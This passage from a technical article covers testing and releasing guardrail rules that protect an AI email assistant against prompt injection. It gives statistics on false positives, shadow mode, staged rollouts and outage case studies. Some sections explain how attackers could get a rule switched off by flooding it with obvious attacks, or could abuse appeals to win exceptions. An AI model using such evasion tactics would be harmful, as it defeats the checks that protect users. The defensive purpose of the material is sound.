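- In the staging environment, the complete guardrail processes a large collection of prompts with the new signatures included. The classifiers haven't changed, so the software reuses their saved scores, which makes this step fast and cheap.
- In production, customers receive the new signatures gradually. Cisco can add a period in shadow mode if the team wants more evidence.

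Releasing a retrained classifier takes days to weeks. The team runs the new and current versions side by side on a selected set of prompts, and the threat-intelligence staff and the classifier's owners review the differences. They write signatures to correct any systematic mistakes, then put the new version into shadow mode before moving customers to it.

The team decides whether to release a rule based on changes in recall, the false-positive rate and the flag rate, which is the share of all requests that the guardrail flags. The flag rate is useful because nobody has to label requests as attacks or legitimate to measure it. If it jumps from 0.2% to 0.6% overnight, the team knows that something has changed before reading any prompts.

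When Cisco can't use a customer's actual prompts, it tests on synthetic or previously captured ones. These tests provide weaker evidence because that customer's employees may write very differently. Swanda and colleagues don't publish the limits a new version must meet, so a team that copies the process has to set its own.

### What 30,000 clean prompts prove

To rule out a false-positive rate above 0.01%, a new rule has to match none of about 30,000 legitimate prompts, as the previous section noted. That number comes from the chance of a clean result on n independent prompts when the rule's true false-positive rate is p:

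(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01% and n = 30,000, this is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rule with a false-positive rate of 0.01% or more would therefore pass this test at most about one time in 20, so the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude too quickly that it never happens.

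Even a few false matches make the test much less reassuring:

| False matches in 30,000 prompts | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Prompts needed to rule out 0.01% with this many matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.016% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 0.021% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 0.035% | 105,000 |

If the test finds a false match and the author narrows the rule, the team needs to test the new version on 30,000 prompts that the author hasn't seen. Passing a retest on the same prompts proves little, because the author adjusted the rule to fit them.

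The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the traffic the rule will be applied to. Real collections of prompts often violate these assumptions in three ways.

Duplicates make the sample smaller than it looks. If the 30,000 prompts are 6,000 different prompts that a scheduled program sent five times each, the team has only 6,000 independent results, because the rule's result is the same for every copy. The upper limit then rises to 0.05%.

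Testing a rule on old traffic shows only how it would have behaved in the past. Traffic saved last spring contains no requests about a product launched in September and no emails from a supplier that joined in August. The rule might block those requests and emails.

Data from one customer supports conclusions about that customer only. A rule that never matches a law firm's prompts could still block a hospital's. To learn how a rule affects customers in general, a provider has to test it on enough customers as well as enough prompts. If a rule causes no trouble for 60 customers chosen at random, it could still cause trouble for up to 5% of the rest, even if each of the 60 supplied thousands of prompts.

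### Reading the new matches

The reviewer should read the new matches in groups. If a rule matches 420 stored prompts that the existing rules let through, and 400 of them contain the same newsletter footer, the reviewer can judge those 400 from one example but should read the other 20 individually.

When a new rule replaces an old one, the reviewer also has to read the inputs that the old rule caught and the new one doesn't. Otherwise, the new rule can pass with fewer false blocks simply because it no longer catches the attack.

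### Shadow mode is not free of risk

Shadow mode solves the problem of old traffic by running the rule on live requests. A service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day sees 30,000 in about 43 minutes. But a sample from a Tuesday morning won't include the invoices that arrive at the end of the month, so an ordinary rule should stay in shadow mode for at least a week. People also have to read a sample of what the rule matched, since the log doesn't show which matches were mistakes.

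For an agent, shadow mode shows only roughly what blocking would do. If the rule matches the third step of a task, the agent still carries on to the fourth, so the log may record several matches in a task that a real block would have ended at the first. Shadow mode also can't show whether the employee would have reworded the request or given up.

A rule in shadow mode still has to run, and running it can be enough to cause an outage. The rule that took down Cloudflare in 2019 was in "simulate" mode, so it couldn't block anything. But it contained a regular expression that tried a huge number of ways to match a text, which used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Graham-Cumming uses a simplified version of the pattern to show how quickly the work grows. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching a string with 20 x's after the equals sign takes 555.

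Cloudflare had tested the rule for missed attacks and false positives, but not for processor use. Teams that write signatures with regular expressions, as many in this field do, should time each one on long and awkward inputs. They should also start shadow mode on a small share of traffic, as they would with a blocking rule.

### What a staged rollout can and can't detect

The first stage of a rollout is usually too small to reveal rare false blocks. On the same service, 1% of traffic for one hour is about 417 requests. If the rule wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, the team has a 66% chance of seeing no false blocks. The first stage is much better at revealing crashes and large mistakes, which show up within a few requests.

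A sensible schedule might be 1% for an hour, 10% for half a day, 50% until the next day, and then everyone. The 10% stage covers about 50,000 requests, which is enough to reveal a false-positive rate of 0.01% if users report their false blocks or reviewers check the blocked requests.

It also matters who receives a new rule first. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company releases new software to its employees first and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those who don't pay. A company with an email assistant could start with its IT staff, who will recognise a fault and know where to report it. But IT staff receive few invoices and could miss a rule that wrongly blocks them, so the next stage should include people from every department.

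### Three updates that broke what they were meant to protect

McAfee, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have each released a protective update that disabled their customers' systems. McAfee's signature matched the wrong file. The other two updates triggered faults that made the software fail, so a perfect false-positive test would not have prevented either outage.

On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent out a signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) confirmed that the signature also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs. On machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus software quarantined the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

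McAfee first said that the signature had passed its quality tests, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. But the company told customers in a document, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, that those tests had not included Service Pack 3 with the current version of its product. A McAfee engineer later explained to customers that a colleague had changed the test environment to match one government customer's systems and nobody had changed it back, according to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010).

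McAfee estimated that the update affected less than 0.5% of its customers, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). Even so, one multinational reportedly had 50,000 computers restarting, and hospitals in Rhode Island turned away some emergency patients. McAfee removed the file from its servers for corporate customers within five hours, but many machines could no longer receive the correction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that companies couldn't undo the update with the tool they had used to distribute it, because the affected machines had lost their network connection. A rollback therefore has to work on machines in the condition the faulty rule leaves them in.

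McAfee then planned to test each signature file in three places and to let customers submit a copy of their standard installation for testing. It also advised customers to wait before installing new signatures. As 404 Tech Support points out, waiting works only if somebody else installs them first. Staging avoids this problem because the provider decides who gets the update first, watches those customers closely and can limit the damage.

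On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released new content for the program that monitors its customers' Windows machines for attacks. The content was meant only to collect data on possible new attack techniques. One of its rules required a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read past the end of the list.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the error got through. The software that checked new content also expected 21 inputs, so it found nothing wrong. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program had never needed to read it. No test used a rule that required a particular value in that field, and the program didn't check that the input existed before reading it.

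CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024). About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied on the checking software and on earlier successes when it released this content. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, releases content in stages with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

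On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its filter needed to inspect larger requests, and the company introduced that change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off using a system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds.

In 2025, Cloudflare used an emergency switch for disabling faulty rules to turn off a rule that starts another set of rules. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule. The older version of its software failed when it looked for results that the skipped rule had never produced. Affected websites returned errors for about 25 minutes. The customers involved accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

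Cloudflare had not tested the emergency switch on every type of rule, and it had not gradually released the change that used the switch. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished building a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically. After the 2019 outage, the company had planned to release its filter rules in stages, as it did with other software, but the faulty change in 2025 was a setting that bypassed that process. A team should therefore list every way a change can reach production, including through its own emergency tools.

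### When a release should stop

A stop condition is a limit that makes software halt or reverse a release without waiting for a person. The figures below are examples for the service with 1,000,000 requests a day.

| Signal | Limit | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic newly blocked | More than 0.05% in an hour, and at least five different users | Return the rule to shadow mode and alert a person |
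| Effect on one department | More than 1% of its requests newly blocked, and at least five different users | Turn the rule off for that department |
| Protected domain, supplier or tool | One match | Return the rule to shadow mode |
| Speed | Checks take 20% longer than before | Return to the previous version |
| Crashes | Any crash in the guardrail | Return to the previous version |

The minimum of five users prevents one block in a small stage from stopping the release. Each department has a separate limit because a rule could block every request from a small finance team and still affect far less than 0.05% of all traffic.

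A large wave of attacks will also trip the cap on newly blocked traffic, even if the rule is working. An attacker who knows this could send thousands of obvious attacks to get the rule switched off and then send the real one. Counting each user, outside sender and repeated text only once makes this harder. Payments and other actions that are hard to undo should fall back to human approval, so that they are still protected when the rule is switched off.

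Cloudflare requires each team to define, before a release, which measurements count as success or failure and what happens if a step fails. This is wise because an engineer who has spent a week on a rule is likely to explain away bad results.

### If the feed, the monitor or the guardrail fails

When a feed stops sending updates, the company should keep its current rules and alert someone after two missed deliveries. It shouldn't assume that there are no new attacks. An empty or shortened feed is more dangerous, because software may withdraw every rule that is missing from it. If one delivery would add or remove more than 5% of the rules, the software should hold it for a person to check.

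If the monitor fails, no release should go any further, since nobody can see whether the new rules are doing harm. If the monitor is still down after 30 minutes, rules released in the past day should go back into shadow mode, while older rules with a good record continue to block. To detect a monitoring failure quickly, the company can send a harmless test message that a known rule should match, and repeat this every few minutes. If no match appears in the log, something between the guardrail and the log has broken.

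A guardrail may be unable to read a new file. In November 2025, an automatic update to Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier caused about two hours and ten minutes of failures. Cloudflare says that the same fault would now make its system reject the new data and continue with the last good version. If no good version exists, some services let traffic through unchecked, while others stop it. An email assistant could use both settings. Without the guardrail, it could still summarise newsletters, but it should not pay bills.

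### Changes that can go live without a person

Automated checks are enough for a change that is narrow, easy to reverse and set to expire. A change that lacks any one of these qualities needs a person's approval.

| Change | Without a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block one malicious file by its fingerprint | Yes, for seven days | It affects only that file, provided the file isn't already common on the company's machines |
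| Remove a long, distinctive attack text from the assistant's copy of an email | Yes, for seven days | The employee still has the original |
| Require approval for one tool after it reads one kind of document | Yes, for 24 hours, if replay predicts few requests | Employees can still finish their work |
| Block a domain that employees used last month | No | The attack may occupy one page of a site that people need |
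| Delete or quarantine emails | No | An employee could miss a deadline before anyone restores the message |
| Release a retrained classifier or change its threshold | No | The verdict on unrelated requests can change |
| Remove a permanent rule | No | A mistake reopens a gap that attackers already know about |

The condition in the first row would have stopped McAfee's signature, because svchost.exe was on every Windows machine its customers owned. Counting how many machines already have a file can catch both an honest mistake and a poisoned feed entry.

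The company also needs a limit on how much traffic its unattended rules can newly block in total. If the limit is 0.02% of traffic, for instance, further rules should wait for a person once the total exceeds it, even if each would pass on its own.

### An emergency path for fast attacks

Staging a rule delays protection while attacks continue. Graham-Cumming describes a spike in attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, shortly after a flaw became public in 2019, and Cloudflare was right to send out a rule quickly. If the service in the earlier examples received the same attack 1,000 times a day, a week in shadow mode would let through 6,300 attacks that a rule with 90% recall could have stopped.

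But a team that skips the week in shadow mode can still keep the other steps. Both Cloudflare outages set off alerts within about three minutes of the change, so a ten-minute first stage would probably have revealed either fault while it affected only a small share of traffic. At 1,000 attacks a day, about seven would arrive in those ten minutes, whereas a fault that took down the whole service for 25 minutes would stop about 17,000 requests.

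| | Normal release | Emergency release |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All relevant traffic | Only the tool, source or text in the report |
| Replay | The full store and a fresh sample | 30,000 recent prompts from several departments |
| Shadow mode | At least a week | Alongside the rollout, on traffic the rule doesn't yet block |
| First stage | 1% of traffic for an hour | 1% of traffic for ten minutes |
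| Lifetime | Until a review after 90 days | 24 hours, with one renewal |
| Approval | The usual reviewers | One named person on call |

Even in an emergency, the team must run the rule in the exact software that customers use, check it against the list of protected domains and tools, and confirm that the rule can be switched off. The first check would have caught CrowdStrike's error, provided the test data made the program evaluate the new rule. If even ten minutes of exposure is unacceptable, the company should disable the affected tool for its own agents while the team writes the rule.

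The people on call also need to be able to reach the controls. In 2019, Cloudflare's staff couldn't log in to their own control panel because the login system depended on the network that had failed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

Emergency paths tend to become the normal path because they are quicker. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was a minor, non-urgent change that went out worldwide because the procedure allowed this for every rule. In its December 2025 plan, the company concluded that instant network-wide changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". A team should count its emergency releases each month. If they make up more than a few percent of all releases, either the normal path is too slow or people are avoiding it.

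### Signs of over-blocking after release

Complaints are a late and incomplete sign. Several others appear in the company's own logs:

- Users reword a blocked request and succeed with nearly the same text.
- Most blocks come from one department, language, supplier or saved template.
- The rule fires at a steady rate during working hours and stops at weekends, which suggests employees more than attackers.
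- Use of one function falls after the release, although nobody has changed the function.
- Reviewers overturn most of the appeals against one rule.
- The rule has fired hundreds of times and nobody has confirmed an attack.

None of these proves that the rule is wrong. Attackers also reword blocked requests, for example, so a person still has to read some of them.

GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* shows how a small error can escape notice. GitHub had left emergency rules in place after past attacks, and they blocked some people who were browsing normally. The company found out from complaints on social media. Its engineers had to compare differently formatted logs from several layers of its systems to find the rule responsible. They could find it much faster if the block message included a reference number identifying the rule and its version.

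### How an appeal changes the rule

An appeal should do more than release one blocked message. When an employee reports a mistake, the software should save the request, the passage that triggered the rule, the source of that passage and the rule's version. If a reviewer agrees that the request was legitimate, the team then does the following:

1. It adds the request to the replay store, so that every later rule has to let it through.
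2. It narrows the rule and releases the result as a new version.
3. It runs the new version on the original attack samples to make sure that it still catches them.
4. It tells the employee that the request will now work.

A company can't calculate the false-positive rate from appeals alone, because most people never appeal. Suppose a rule blocks 300 requests, 50 users appeal and reviewers uphold 40 of the appeals. At least 13% of the blocks were wrong, but the true share could be much higher. Reviewing a random 50 of the other 250 blocks would give a better estimate, which the company can use in the break-even calculation from the previous section.

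An upheld appeal also shouldn't automatically create an exception. An attacker with an employee's account could appeal against a block on a harmless-looking message and later use the exception for an attack. The reviewer should narrow the rule for everyone instead of exempting a sender or a phrase, unless the company has confirmed who the sender is.

### Expiry and renewal

GitHub's old rules wrongly blocked only about 3 or 4 of every 100,000 requests. A test on 30,000 legitimate prompts would have shown no false matches about a third of the time, so testing before release can't reliably find errors this rare. The rules had also been reasonable when GitHub wrote them, because the patterns they described came mostly from attackers at the time, but some legitimate software sent similar requests.

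GitHub fixed the problem by comparing what each rule was blocking with what its author had meant it to block. It removed the rules that no longer served their purpose, and it now treats emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them. To be able to make the same comparison, a team should save every new rule with the report that prompted it, a few attack samples, and the number of matches its author expects.

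On the review date, the reviewer reads the matches from the past month. A rule that caught 12 attacks and blocked two legitimate requests should probably stay. If a rule caught no attacks and blocked 40 legitimate requests, the team should withdraw or narrow it, unless the attack it guards against would be catastrophic. If another defence now catches the same samples, the rule adds only false blocks and processing time.

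When an unattended rule reaches its expiry date, the software can return it to shadow mode instead of deleting it. The rule then stops blocking people, but the log still shows whether the attack is continuing. If it is, a person can reactivate the rule in minutes.

Rules should be withdrawn in stages, just as they are released. On 20 February 2026, a task meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from Cloudflare's network caused another outage. Engineers had built the task as part of the programme to make changes safer, because removing the addresses by hand was risky (Cloudflare, 2026). A program that removes expired rules can fail in a similar way, so it should remove a few at a time and stop if attacks or errors increase.
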